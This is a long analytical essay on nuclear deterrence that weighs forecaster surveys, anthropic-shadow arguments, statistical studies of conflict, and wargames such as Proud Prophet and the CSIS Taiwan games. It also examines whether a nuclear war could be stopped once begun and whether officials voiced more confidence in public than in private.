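Scouras, in *Reflections*, doubts that anyone can yet use the method to measure the risk of deterrence failing. People, unlike the parts of a reactor, adapt and do things nobody listed. Experts also tend to be too sure of the probabilities they give, and Scouras found this even among statisticians. Hellman supplied the probabilities himself, which Scouras advises analysts not to do.

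Scouras also distrusts calculations that repeat the same yearly risk for many decades. Hellman wrote that nuclear war is inevitable on the current path, which follows if the yearly risk never falls. But if a yearly risk of 1 per cent shrank by a fiftieth each year, the chance of a war ever happening would level off at about 39 per cent. Scouras still sees value in estimating the risk, because even a careful analysis that showed only that it might be high or low would undermine the common belief that it is low.

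### What forecasters expect

Asking many people reduces dependence on one person's judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) describes a survey run in spring 2024 by a team led by the Forecasting Research Institute. The team asked nuclear experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. A single nuclear bomb on a military port would be a deterrence failure but would probably kill far fewer people than that.

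| Group | People | Median (middle) answer | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

Spread over 21 years, the experts' median estimate is about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05 per cent. Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year implies a 19 per cent chance by 2045, slightly above the middle half of the experts' estimates. All these rates are consistent with 81 years without nuclear war.

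The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The researchers emailed 514 experts directly, but participation was voluntary, and people who worry about nuclear war may have been more willing to spend hours on a survey about it. The questions were also hard to answer consistently. The researchers discarded at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters because it contradicted their other answers or their written reasons.

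The two groups differed most over mistaken launches. The median expert saw a 1.3 per cent chance that, by 2030, a government would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.1 per cent chance. Both groups thought the danger would depend heavily on crises. The median member of each group thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and expected it to more than double the risk.

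Past forecasts help little in deciding whom to believe. In 2005, 79 security experts surveyed for US Senator Richard Lugar gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, which was the more likely outcome by their own estimate.

Forecasts about a single crisis can vary much more. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described an exercise from March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02 per cent and the lowest was four million times smaller, so any one estimate would have depended more on the forecaster than on the danger.

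### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Some philosophers question whether a record of survival is ordinary evidence. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, and concluded that people who estimate these risks from past frequency will systematically underestimate them. In their main example, each period of history has a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and humanity survives only one eruption in ten. A period therefore has a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors would find an eruption in 5 of every 55 past periods, or about 9 per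 cent, and the true risk is 5.5 times that rate.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts this calculation but argues that it answers the wrong question, because it assumes a known risk and works out what survivors would see. Real survivors have to estimate the risk from what they have seen, and Thomas argues that their long survival is strong evidence that the risk is low.

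Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. If the risk of an eruption in each period is 50 per cent, the chance that exactly one occurs and they survive it is about 0.05 per cent. If the risk is one in 11, that chance is 3.9 per cent, or 72 times as high. The survivors should therefore estimate that the risk is close to the rate they observe.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. Her life never depended on the eruptions, so she can treat their frequency as ordinary evidence. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion, even though they could not have observed a fatal eruption in the past.

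People convinced by the original argument often think of a fishing net with six-inch holes. A woman who catches only large fish with it learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond, because they would have slipped through. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the number of small fish. But whether anyone is alive this late in history depends directly on how dangerous the world is. He admits that his case relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

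*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the argument to the Cold War and rejects it. In a simple version, the Cold War is equally likely to have had a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. People living afterwards are nine times as likely to exist in the second case, so they should lower their confidence in the first from 50 to 10 per cent. The two main rules philosophers use for reasoning about one's own existence both give this answer if equal numbers of people live before and after the danger.

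Thomas's reply is persuasive, but even if he were wrong, the worry would have limited force for nuclear deterrence. A bomb on one city, or even a war that killed a tenth of humanity, would leave billions of people to record it. Only a war that killed nearly everyone could go unrecorded. The survival arithmetic therefore still applies to nuclear use in general, though the lower rates remain uncertain.

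### Whether the bomb prevents wars

Researchers can get more evidence by also counting conventional wars and comparing countries with and without nuclear weapons. They usually study pairs of countries year by year. An earlier study suggested that two nuclear-armed countries were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used what they considered more suitable methods and found no significant difference.

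Such different results are possible because wars are rare and few countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose a pair of rivals without nuclear weapons fights a war once every 500 years on average, and all nuclear-armed pairs together have been rivals for a total of 500 years. If the weapons made no difference, a researcher would expect one war between nuclear-armed rivals, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance of none. A method that treats zero wars as proof of near-perfect safety can then produce an enormous estimate of the weapons' effect. The result could also depend on whether a borderline case such as Kargil counts as a war. Bell and Miller's finding means that the data do not establish a large effect, but it does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect.

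A second difficulty is that governments tend to build the bomb when they have dangerous enemies. If they would otherwise fight those enemies twice as often as ordinary rivals fight each other, and nuclear weapons halve the risk, both groups will fight equally often. A simple comparison would then show no effect, even though the weapons had prevented half the wars in the nuclear group.

Bell and Miller also found that pairs of countries in which only one had the bomb had more low-level conflict, but not more war. They thought governments expanded their ambitions after acquiring it. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) showed that this result depended heavily on including every possible pair and treating them as broadly alike. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have no reason to fight. With methods that allowed for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect became much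 less reliable, and Suh found evidence of deterrence instead.

Findings also depend on what researchers count as conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the idea that fear of nuclear war may move violence elsewhere without ending the rivalry.

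### Whether nuclear threats win disputes

*Compellence* is the use of a threat to make an opponent give something up. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, collected more than 200 demands that governments backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. Demands from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others, even after the researchers tried to account for governments choosing when to make threats. They attribute this to nuclear weapons being poor tools for seizing territory and to the serious consequences a state would face for using them as punishment in a minor dispute.

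Matthew Kroenig seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, compared the two studies. Kroenig argued that nuclear superiority gives a country an advantage in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons make threats work better. Both could be right if a larger arsenal helps against a nuclear-armed rival but having the bomb adds little to most demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann have nevertheless criticised Kroenig's claims directly. More recently, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

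A failure to compel does not show that deterrence fails too. A government that refuses to hand over territory under nuclear threat may still be too frightened to invade the country threatening it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* adds that a nuclear-armed state can sometimes take what it wants without demanding it first, as Russia did in Ukraine, because others fear that resisting could lead to nuclear use. Such cases would not appear in a list of demands.

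Deterrence is harder to count than compellence because its successes are attacks that did not happen. Suppose 100 governments consider attacking a nuclear-armed state. Ninety drop the idea because they fear retaliation, and ten attack anyway. A researcher who lists only attacks will find the ten failures of deterrence and miss the ninety successes. But counting every peaceful government as deterred would overstate the success of deterrence, because many never wanted to attack. Archives sometimes contain plans that governments dropped, but when the danger was so obvious that a leader never asked for a plan, there is no record for historians to find.

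## Whether a nuclear war could be stopped once begun

Bussiere's warning that "everything unravels" if deterrence fails could refer to plans for conventional war, governments' control over escalation, or society. A nuclear explosion over a port could ruin a campaign plan while leaving both governments able to negotiate. If they then lost control of the fighting, the war could destroy their countries.

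Conventional war plans are the most fragile once nuclear weapons are used. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes a war game in which eight American warheads neutralised all the Chinese ground forces on Taiwan, which China had spent weeks landing and supplying. People disagree much more about whether leaders could stop the war after such a strike.

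### What stopping would take

Strategists call the attempt to limit a war already under way *intra-war deterrence*. Williams (2024), in *Project Atom 2024*, describes it as the use of threats to influence an enemy's actions during a conflict. It is difficult because each side is trying to win while persuading the other not to use its most powerful weapons.

Such a threat works only if the enemy still has a lot to lose. In the earlier example, an adversary that would lose 1,000 from full retaliation and 200 from holding back was deterred if it thought the chance of retaliation was more than about 20 per cent. If American strikes have already done 600 of that damage, further retaliation can do only another 400, and the threshold rises to about 50 per cent. A government that wants to stop the war must therefore spare much of what it could destroy.

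A government trying to stop a nuclear war needs working communications so that it can tell its own forces to stop and tell the enemy that it has done so. Someone with the authority to accept a ceasefire must also survive on each side, and an attack on a capital could kill everyone who has that authority.

Both sides also need nuclear forces they can hold back without losing them. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that after 2017 Russia grew more afraid of an American attack on its nuclear forces, and that this fear could limit its ability to use nuclear weapons in small steps. Commanders who expect to lose their remaining missiles have a reason to fire many of them at once.

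Finally, stopping a nuclear war depends on the enemy understanding restraint correctly. A pause in the strikes could be an offer of peace, a sign of fear or the result of a broken radio link.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding on each side, all ten would hold only about 11 per cent of the time. But leaders can improve the odds by sparing each other's capitals and command networks, and they would have strong reasons to do so. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) says that writers on nuclear escalation tend to leave out the reasons for restraint.

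### What the American war plan contains

U.S. Strategic Command has prepared for a war that continues after deterrence fails. In 2017 it declassified parts of a plan for using its forces, *USSTRATCOM OPLAN 8010-12, Strategic Deterrence and Force Employment* (2012). The plan lists three ways deterrence could fail. Planners might misunderstand how an adversary makes decisions, the adversary might misread American actions, or the United States might have no way of influencing that adversary.

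If deterrence failed, the planners wanted to end the fighting "at the lowest practicable level" that still met American objectives. They thought this required being able to match an adversary at several levels of conflict. Colby and Correll now make a similar argument for more limited options.

The plan has six phases, numbered 0 to 5, that run from peacetime deterrence through a crisis and open war to recovery. In phase 4, Strategic Command would keep enough forces to deter other countries "after an exchange with one or more adversaries". In phase 5, it would rebuild its forces while a civil authority ran the former enemy state. The president and the secretary of state would conduct diplomacy throughout, partly to restore deterrence.

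The planners therefore expected a government, an economy and some usable forces to survive. That may be realistic after a small exchange with a regional power, but it is hard to imagine a civil authority taking over Russia after a large exchange. The six phases came from a standard model for military campaigns, and the planners noted that some activities might not apply to every adversary.

The plan also required communications that would work in "nuclear environments", and warned that several adversaries could attack American leaders with little or no notice. The command may not be able to meet these requirements. Censors removed most of the plan's assumptions and all of its strike options, so outsiders cannot tell how the command expected to persuade an enemy to stop.

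### What happened in Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon tested its war plans in a secret game called Proud Prophet. Several hundred people took part over 12 days of round-the-clock play. Schelling, who had suggested the game, directed the umpires. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top military officer, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the players.

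War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the game mainly from the accounts of Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken, who were there. The Soviet team attacked West Germany with a biological agent, then with its army and chemical weapons. When NATO's front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team answered in kind.

In the game, both sides then struck ports and bridges with larger weapons, and later attacked military bases with strategic ones. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. With western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger ordered a massive nuclear attack. The game ended with half a billion people dead.

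In a passage reproduced in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, Jacobsen writes that the players went through many scenarios, with and without China or Britain, and that every one ended in the same total destruction. She draws the broader conclusion that "there is no such thing as de-escalation."

The public record does not show whether a nuclear war could be stopped once begun. War Room describes a single course of events, and the Defense Department has censored the official report so heavily that its findings are missing. The surviving text supports a narrower conclusion, that signals one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand. Jacobsen's statement that every scenario ended the same way is based on what Bracken told her.

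The American team was also following NATO doctrine, whose stages were, in order, direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear attack. The game showed that following this doctrine to its last stage could destroy Europe, but not that every other strategy would. Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey learned from the result and rejected both launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons.

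### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a more open set of games. In each, China invaded Taiwan in 2028 and the United States and Japan defended it. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports the results of 15 games with 85 participants. The Defense Department paid for the work.

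Two China teams opened with a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to disable electronics. Teams started using nuclear weapons in eight other cases. In seven, China's invasion was failing and its team gambled on rescuing it with nuclear weapons, typically 12 to 30. In the eighth, a US team wrongly believed it was losing. The table shows the outcomes of the seven games that China escalated.

| American response | Games | Outcome |
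|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the war | 2 | Ceasefire, with China keeping part of Taiwan |
| Attack China's nuclear forces | 1 | Ceasefire, with China keeping part of Taiwan |
| Attack cities, or military and economic targets inside them | 3 | Global nuclear war |
| Attack Chinese forces in the battle area | 1 | Ceasefire, with China's forces on Taiwan destroyed |

Four of the seven simulated wars stopped before they became global, so the players did not find escalation inevitable. But two of those four ended because the Americans gave up. In the game where the Americans attacked China's nuclear forces, China destroyed several American cities with its surviving missiles before the ceasefire. Only one US team used nuclear weapons and got a result it could accept.

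Some US teams at first ignored the Chinese nuclear attack and kept fighting with conventional weapons. China then used more nuclear weapons, and those teams had to choose between withdrawing and using nuclear weapons themselves. Threats on behalf of an ally worked better. China teams used nuclear weapons against American forces or territory in five cases but against Japan in only one.

The three global wars in the table's seven games are not a reliable estimate of the chance of global war. Even if the games had been random samples of real wars, seven cases would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent. They were not random samples, because the designers told the players to act as military commanders and played down politics. A real president might refuse to fire out of fear or moral revulsion, or might fire when a commander would not.

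The games are better evidence about motives. China teams knew that the United States could devastate their country, but the difference between 300 weapons and 1,000 did not matter to them, as Waltz would have expected. In most of the games, US teams drove China to desperation simply by winning, which Waltz thought nobody would do to a nuclear power. Cancian concludes that American diplomats should prepare peace terms in advance that would let China stop without humiliation.

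### Whether an enemy would take restraint for weakness

CSIS also asked five specialists how the United States should respond to nuclear attacks by Russia and China in the same week of 2027. In the scenario, both countries are losing conventional wars. Russia uses low-yield weapons in Poland and against NATO troops near Kaliningrad, causing about 1,000 casualties. The next day China strikes an American naval base in the Philippines, causing 15,000 casualties.

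Only Gregory Weaver recommended a nuclear response, arguing that a conventional one might encourage both enemies to escalate further. Christopher Ford wanted to continue the conventional campaigns, which were succeeding, and keep nuclear weapons ready in case of another attack. Ankit Panda and another contributor, Gibbons, recommended conventional strikes on the units that had fired the weapons. Melanie Sisson wanted to halt offensive operations and hold the existing lines.

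The proposals rested on different explanations of why deterrence had failed. Ford thought Russia and China had come to doubt American resolve over many years. If so, a show of resolve could help stop them. Panda put more weight on the speed of their conventional defeats. If that was the main cause, a stronger attack could make them more desperate. In the formula used earlier, Ford thought *p*, the expected chance of retaliation, was too low, while Panda's explanation was that *S*, the loss from holding back, was too high.

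The Taiwan games favour Panda's explanation, but a game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 2026 gave Weaver more support. Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*. The scenario involved wars in Europe, Korea and Taiwan. When Russia used nuclear weapons, half of the American players escalated, but most preferred to do so with conventional weapons. The adversary side saw this as a sign that the Americans feared nuclear war, and kept fighting. The restrained response in Europe also led to bolder moves in Asia, where China eventually sank an American aircraft carrier with a nuclear weapon.

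No course of action worked consistently. American escalation sometimes achieved its aim and sometimes failed disastrously. Participants had also completed 106 solo games beforehand, with AI playing the other countries, so some of the reactions may reflect the software more than any foreign government. The players knew more about discouraging further attacks than about ending a war, and their only shared framework was Strategic Command's method from 2006.

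The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took a tabletop exercise it held as evidence that leaders could keep a nuclear conflict below the level of a large strategic exchange. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) draws on that exercise, held the previous October, in which the Americans' early reluctance to risk escalation ended in conventional defeat.

The exercise shows that experts can imagine a nuclear war staying limited. It is weak evidence that a real one would, because it was a single exercise run by people who already thought this possible. Two months earlier, Keay and Peters (2025) had called the belief that nuclear war always becomes uncontrolled "an assumption not rooted in evidence" in *Learning to Love the Bomb*. They are right that this belief is unproven, but there is also no proof that a nuclear war can be kept under control.

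Other wargame designers script the first nuclear strike. In CNAS (2024), China struck while slightly ahead in one exercise and slightly behind in another, and the players then responded freely. Scripting the strike ensures that players face the question of how to stop a nuclear war, but it cannot show how likely the first strike is.

### A nuclear explosion in space

A nuclear explosion in orbit might kill nobody directly but still make a war harder to stop. Defense One (2026) cites a Secure World Foundation estimate that such a weapon could destroy large numbers of satellites. The explosion would first damage those in its line of sight, and others would fail later as they passed through the radiation it had added to the belts around the Earth. The main American warning satellites might survive a low explosion because they orbit much higher than most others, but armed forces also rely on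 lower satellites to communicate and to watch each other.

The Mitchell Institute, an American research group that studies air and space power, included this danger in a workshop in January 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *How to Earn Space Superiority* (2026), four teams, each responsible for a different region, worked through five increasingly serious scenarios over an imagined 180 days. China began by capturing a satellite as a show of force. By the end, someone had set off a nuclear weapon, and the players did not know who.

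A government that does not know who attacked it cannot threaten or negotiate with the attacker, which undermines intra-war deterrence. It may also blame the wrong country. Mitchell Institute's *2025 MI SPACE Workshop Conflict in Space Rollout* (2026) reports that escalation became harder to control when adversaries worked together, and that frequent minor attacks had made the American players more tolerant of hostile acts that could quickly escalate.

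On 23 March 2026, US Space Command held an exercise on weapons of mass destruction in space, according to *USSPACECOM executes inaugural APOLLO INSIGHT commercial integration wargame series* (Burns, 2026). Officials, allies and satellite companies discussed a worst-case scenario, but the command did not publish what it learned. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Space Nuclear Weapons Analysis* warns that policymakers lack clear plans for confirming such a threat, resisting blackmail based on it or recovering from an explosion.

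### Why military exercises end in all-out war

General Hyten is widely quoted as saying in 2018 that Strategic Command's big nuclear exercise always "ends bad", meaning that it ends in global nuclear war. The quotation usually appears without the rest of his remarks, so it is unclear whether the officers chose that ending or the script required it.

The available evidence suggests that the script played a large part in how these exercises ended. Strategic Command uses its annual exercise, Global Thunder, to practise operating all its forces under the worst conditions. Brigadier General Bowen told Breaking Defense (2017) that the simulated war gradually cuts the command's communications until only an airborne command post is left. An exercise that stopped after one nuclear explosion would not test that aircraft.

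The National Security Archive recounts that in NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983, a first limited nuclear strike failed to stop the enemy, so commanders practised a second, larger round of nuclear attacks. The exercise then ended because the staff had finished rehearsing the procedures it was designed to test.

Hyten's remark is therefore weak evidence that a real war could not be stopped, but it does raise the concern that officers rehearse launching weapons far more often than they rehearse a ceasefire. The Arms Control Association's *Stratcom Completes 'Global Thunder'* quotes Rear Admiral Daniel Fillion, then Strategic Command's director of global operations, as saying in 2017 that in a strategic exchange "nobody wins", but also that a fight would be short and "we will come out victorious".

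### Jacobsen's 72 minutes

Jacobsen imagines a war that nobody has time to stop. North Korea fires a one-megaton warhead at Washington without warning, and one of its submarines then fires a missile at a nuclear power plant in California. The United States responds with 50 land-based missiles, which must fly over Russia to reach North Korea. Russian leaders, relying on poor satellites, conclude that the missiles are aimed at them and fire back. The war becomes global within 72 minutes of the first launch.

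Michael Ard, a retired CIA officer, reviewed Jacobsen for the agency's journal. He accepts that North Korea has the technical means for such an attack and finds the confusion in Washington plausible. But he thinks North Korea's leaders still seem more committed to survival than to national suicide. He also argues that American defences, though flawed, might be good enough to discourage a surprise attack. He concludes that the story does not show that deterrence theory is defunct.

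James Ragland, who is retired from the US Air Force, objects that Jacobsen describes a worst case that leaves little room for diplomacy or safeguards. She largely omits legal checks, consultation between agencies and the role of allies. These exist, but most take time. A lawyer may have approved a strike option years earlier, and an ally may not be reachable within six minutes.

Even after the first launch, four things must go wrong for the war to spread to Russia. The president has to choose missiles that fly over Russia, though submarines in the Pacific could fire on a different path. Russian satellites have to give a wrong reading of where the missiles are going, Washington has to fail to reach Moscow, and Russian leaders have to decide to fire. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. That would be a terrible risk, but it is far from the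 inevitability depicted in the story.

*Rethinking Armageddon* (Krepinevich and Cohn, 2016) points out that scenarios are meant to help planners question their assumptions and notice what might divert events, not to predict the future. Jacobsen's book does this well for the flight path over Russia. It is much less useful for judging a war that starts with one small weapon in a regional conflict, when both capitals are intact and leaders have hours or days between decisions.

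### What would be left

How much of society would survive depends mostly on how far the war escalated before it stopped. The attacks in the Project Atom scenario would cause about 16,000 casualties, a catastrophe that the countries involved could survive. A larger war could also kill people far from the fighting, because smoke from burning cities could reach the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and damage harvests.

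The most widely cited recent estimates come from the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues, who in 2022 modelled the effect of nuclear war on food supplies. The table below shows some of their results. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food.

| War in the model | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
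| India and Pakistan, larger war | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In 2019 another team, led by Owen Brian Toon, estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the Earth's surface by 2 to 5 °C. Such figures depend heavily on how much of each city burns and how high the smoke rises. Researchers at Los Alamos found in 2018 that a war with 100 small weapons would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere and have little effect on the climate. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos researchers had modelled an area with too little to burn.

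The National Academies reviewed this research for Congress in 2025. They traced the effects of nuclear war from explosions and fires to smoke, climate, crops and the economy, and found large uncertainties and gaps in the data. They called for scientists to compare their models more systematically. The famine estimates are therefore plausible but far from settled, though the direct deaths alone would make a large nuclear war the worst disaster in recorded history.

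In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) argues that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe but would not end humanity. This is consistent with the model's worst case, in which more than two billion people survive. Many survivors would still lose the trade, medicine and government they depend on, so society could break down.

The best argument for preparing to stop a nuclear war once it has begun is that a large one would be far worse than a small one. If better communications and peace plans cut the chance that a limited exchange becomes a general war from 60 to 40 per cent, they would prevent a third of such general wars. But if the same preparations made leaders confident enough to start limited exchanges 50 per cent more often, there would be just as many general wars as before.

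## Whether officials are surer in public than in private

Jacobsen pairs Strategic Command's two statements in a way that implies officials trust deterrence less than they say. The Sandia remark is weak evidence for this, because the laboratory published it. Better evidence comes from former officials' later accounts of what they thought in office, and from cases in which a government kept quiet about a fault in its weapons. Some officials did hide doubts, mainly about whether a president would use nuclear weapons. They have been more open about the chance that an adversary would not be deterred.

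### McNamara's advice to two presidents

In the 1960s NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if its conventional forces could not stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, recalls in *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995) that in long private conversations he urged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson "never, under any circumstances," to start using nuclear weapons. He believed they both agreed. None of them could say so publicly, because it contradicted NATO's policy.

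If McNamara's account is accurate, the United States spent years making a threat that its leaders had privately ruled out. But he wrote three decades later, when both presidents were dead, and he could only say what he believed they had accepted. A president who agreed with him in private might also have decided differently if Soviet tanks had been crossing Germany.

McNamara voiced some of his doubts openly. In an interview from about 1986, WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, he recalled proposing in 1962 that NATO rely less on nuclear weapons, and said the allies took five years to agree. He also said there had never been a military rationale for the 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons the United States kept in Europe. He admitted that renouncing first use makes a deterrent less credible, but thought stronger conventional forces could make up for it.

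The Soviet Union never invaded, but this does not show that the bluff worked. McNamara thought the conventional balance had kept the peace, in which case the nuclear threat was unnecessary. If he was wrong, the threat may have deterred Soviet leaders because they could not be sure it was empty. By the time of the interview, he thought the threat was becoming less effective. He said that six of the eight retired heads of the British armed forces had declared that they would never recommend using nuclear weapons first.

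### Why allies hear more confidence than adversaries need

Henry Kissinger publicly questioned the American guarantee to Europe two years after leaving office as secretary of state. At a conference on NATO's future, held in Brussels from 1 to 3 September 1979 according to RAND's *Counterforce Conventional Arms and Confusion*, he called it "absurd" to base Western strategy on a threat of "mutual suicide" and told the Europeans to stop asking for assurances that Americans could not mean. In 1984 he argued in Time's *A Plan to Reshape NATO* that the Soviet Union's nuclear parity with the United States had removed much of the threat's credibility.

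The Soviet Union had reached rough parity while Kissinger was still in government, so he had much the same grounds for doubt when he was giving allies such assurances himself. But he went to Brussels to argue for stronger forces, so he had a reason to make the existing strategy sound hopeless.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, explained why officials might overstate their confidence to allies. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* quotes his remark that it took "only five per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians" but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. An American official who privately put the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent could therefore believe that Moscow was deterred and still feel obliged to tell the West Germans that retaliation was certain.

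Healey chose his percentages to make a point, and whether 5 per cent is enough depends on the situation. In the earlier calculation, it was about enough to deter a leader who would lose a border province by holding back, but far too little to deter one facing the fall of the regime. Santoro and Glosserman (2016) argue in *Healey is Wrong* that his rule no longer holds and that deterring adversaries has become the harder task.

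Strong assurances can also frighten the people they are meant to reassure. In 2021, Sukin surveyed 1,233 people in Britain about an imagined Russian attack on a NATO member, and varied how credible the American guarantee appeared. A more credible guarantee made respondents more afraid that the United States would drag Britain into a war, and more willing to spend money on British nuclear forces. Britain has its own nuclear weapons, so people in Germany or Japan might react differently. Sukin points out that British ministers had similar fears in the 1950s, when they wanted thermonuclear weapons partly to gain influence over Washington.

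### What Butler learned in command

General Lee Butler took charge of the American bombers and land-based missiles in January 1991 and later became the first head of Strategic Command. In a speech in Montreal in March 1999, five years after he retired, he said the superpowers had avoided nuclear war through "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and that he suspected divine intervention had contributed most.

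In *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, Butler attributes much of his change of mind to what he read after taking command. He had served for 30 years without full access to the nuclear war plan. It assigned about 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets, and he decided to examine every target himself. He doubted that anyone had done so before, because different staff groups handled different sections. He concluded that the plan was the most "absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed, except possibly for its Soviet counterpart.

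Butler said he had taken much of deterrence "on faith", so his confidence for most of his career was probably sincere. This should trouble anyone who relies on officers' assurances, because an officer may sound confident without having seen the evidence that would raise doubts.

Once in command, Butler told his superiors in Washington about his concerns and acted on them. By his account, he cut the number of targets by three-quarters and withdrew his support for $40 billion of new weapons programmes, all of which the government cancelled. He also recommended taking the bombers off alert, and President George H. W. Bush agreed. The public could see many of these changes but didn't know how badly Butler thought of the plan behind them.

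His remark about luck is a judgement on the whole Cold War, and he did not support it with an estimate of the risk. He cited accidents, including a B-52 crash in North Carolina after which, he said, six of the seven safety devices on one bomb had failed. That bomb may have come close to exploding, but this does not show that the Soviet Union would have mistaken the explosion for an attack.

### Britain's failed Trident tests

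Britain has fired few of its Trident missiles, and the last two known tests failed. In June 2016 the submarine HMS Vengeance launched an unarmed missile off Florida, and it went off course. Theresa May learned of the test when she became prime minister that July, according to the BBC, shortly before MPs voted to replace the submarines. She had not told Parliament about the failure when the Sunday Times revealed it seven months after the launch.

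On 23 January 2017 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told MPs that the government had "absolute confidence" in the deterrent and refused to give details. He told a Labour MP who wanted more openness that the security of the deterrent was one of the few matters Parliament could not discuss openly (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Beamish*, 2017). In another reply, he said the government would not have called the vote if it had doubted the missile system (Parallel Parliament, 2017). The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017) described Trident's capability and effectiveness as "unquestionable".

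The second failure came on 30 January 2024, when a missile from HMS Vanguard fell into the sea. The Sun broke the story three weeks later, and The Press and Journal reported that Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, still had "absolute confidence". In his statement, carried in Joint Forces News' *Statement on HMS Vanguard Demonstration and Shakedown*, he admitted an "anomaly" but called it "event specific" and said it had no implications for the reliability of the other missiles.

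By contrast, Hyten (2018), in *U.S. Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Opening Remarks*, told a public audience that a US land-based missile had developed a fault in flight the previous morning and that testers had destroyed it.

| Failed test | When the public learned of the failure | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Trident, HMS Vengeance, June 2016 | After seven months, from a newspaper | They refused to discuss it |
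| Minuteman III, California, 31 July 2018 | By the next day, when General Hyten spoke about it | An unsafe flight, cause not yet known |
| Trident, HMS Vanguard, 30 January 2024 | After three weeks, from a newspaper | An "event specific" anomaly |

Hyten risked less by being open, because the United States had submarines and bombers as well as land-based missiles, which it tested about four times a year. Britain depends on a single type of missile and had tested it only five times in 16 years, so each failure attracts far more attention.

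Secrecy was still hard to justify on security grounds. In the Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Admiral Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said that Britain warned Russia before each test and that a Russian ship had regularly watched. The Russians would have known that the missile had not reached its target area. West called it stupid to hide a minor malfunction and complained that the silence had cast needless doubt on a system he trusted completely. Julian Lewis' *Defence Trident Missile Test Launch* shows that Fallon declined to appear before the committee, although its chair had offered to hear some answers in closed session.

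Anyone who noticed the government's silence after the test could guess that the missile had failed, because the government had released film of earlier successes. Arab News' *UK has ‘confidence’ in nuclear system despite misfire* quotes Shapps as saying that it was "longstanding practice" not to comment on such tests, but West said the navy had filmed and publicised every firing he knew of in the previous 20 years.

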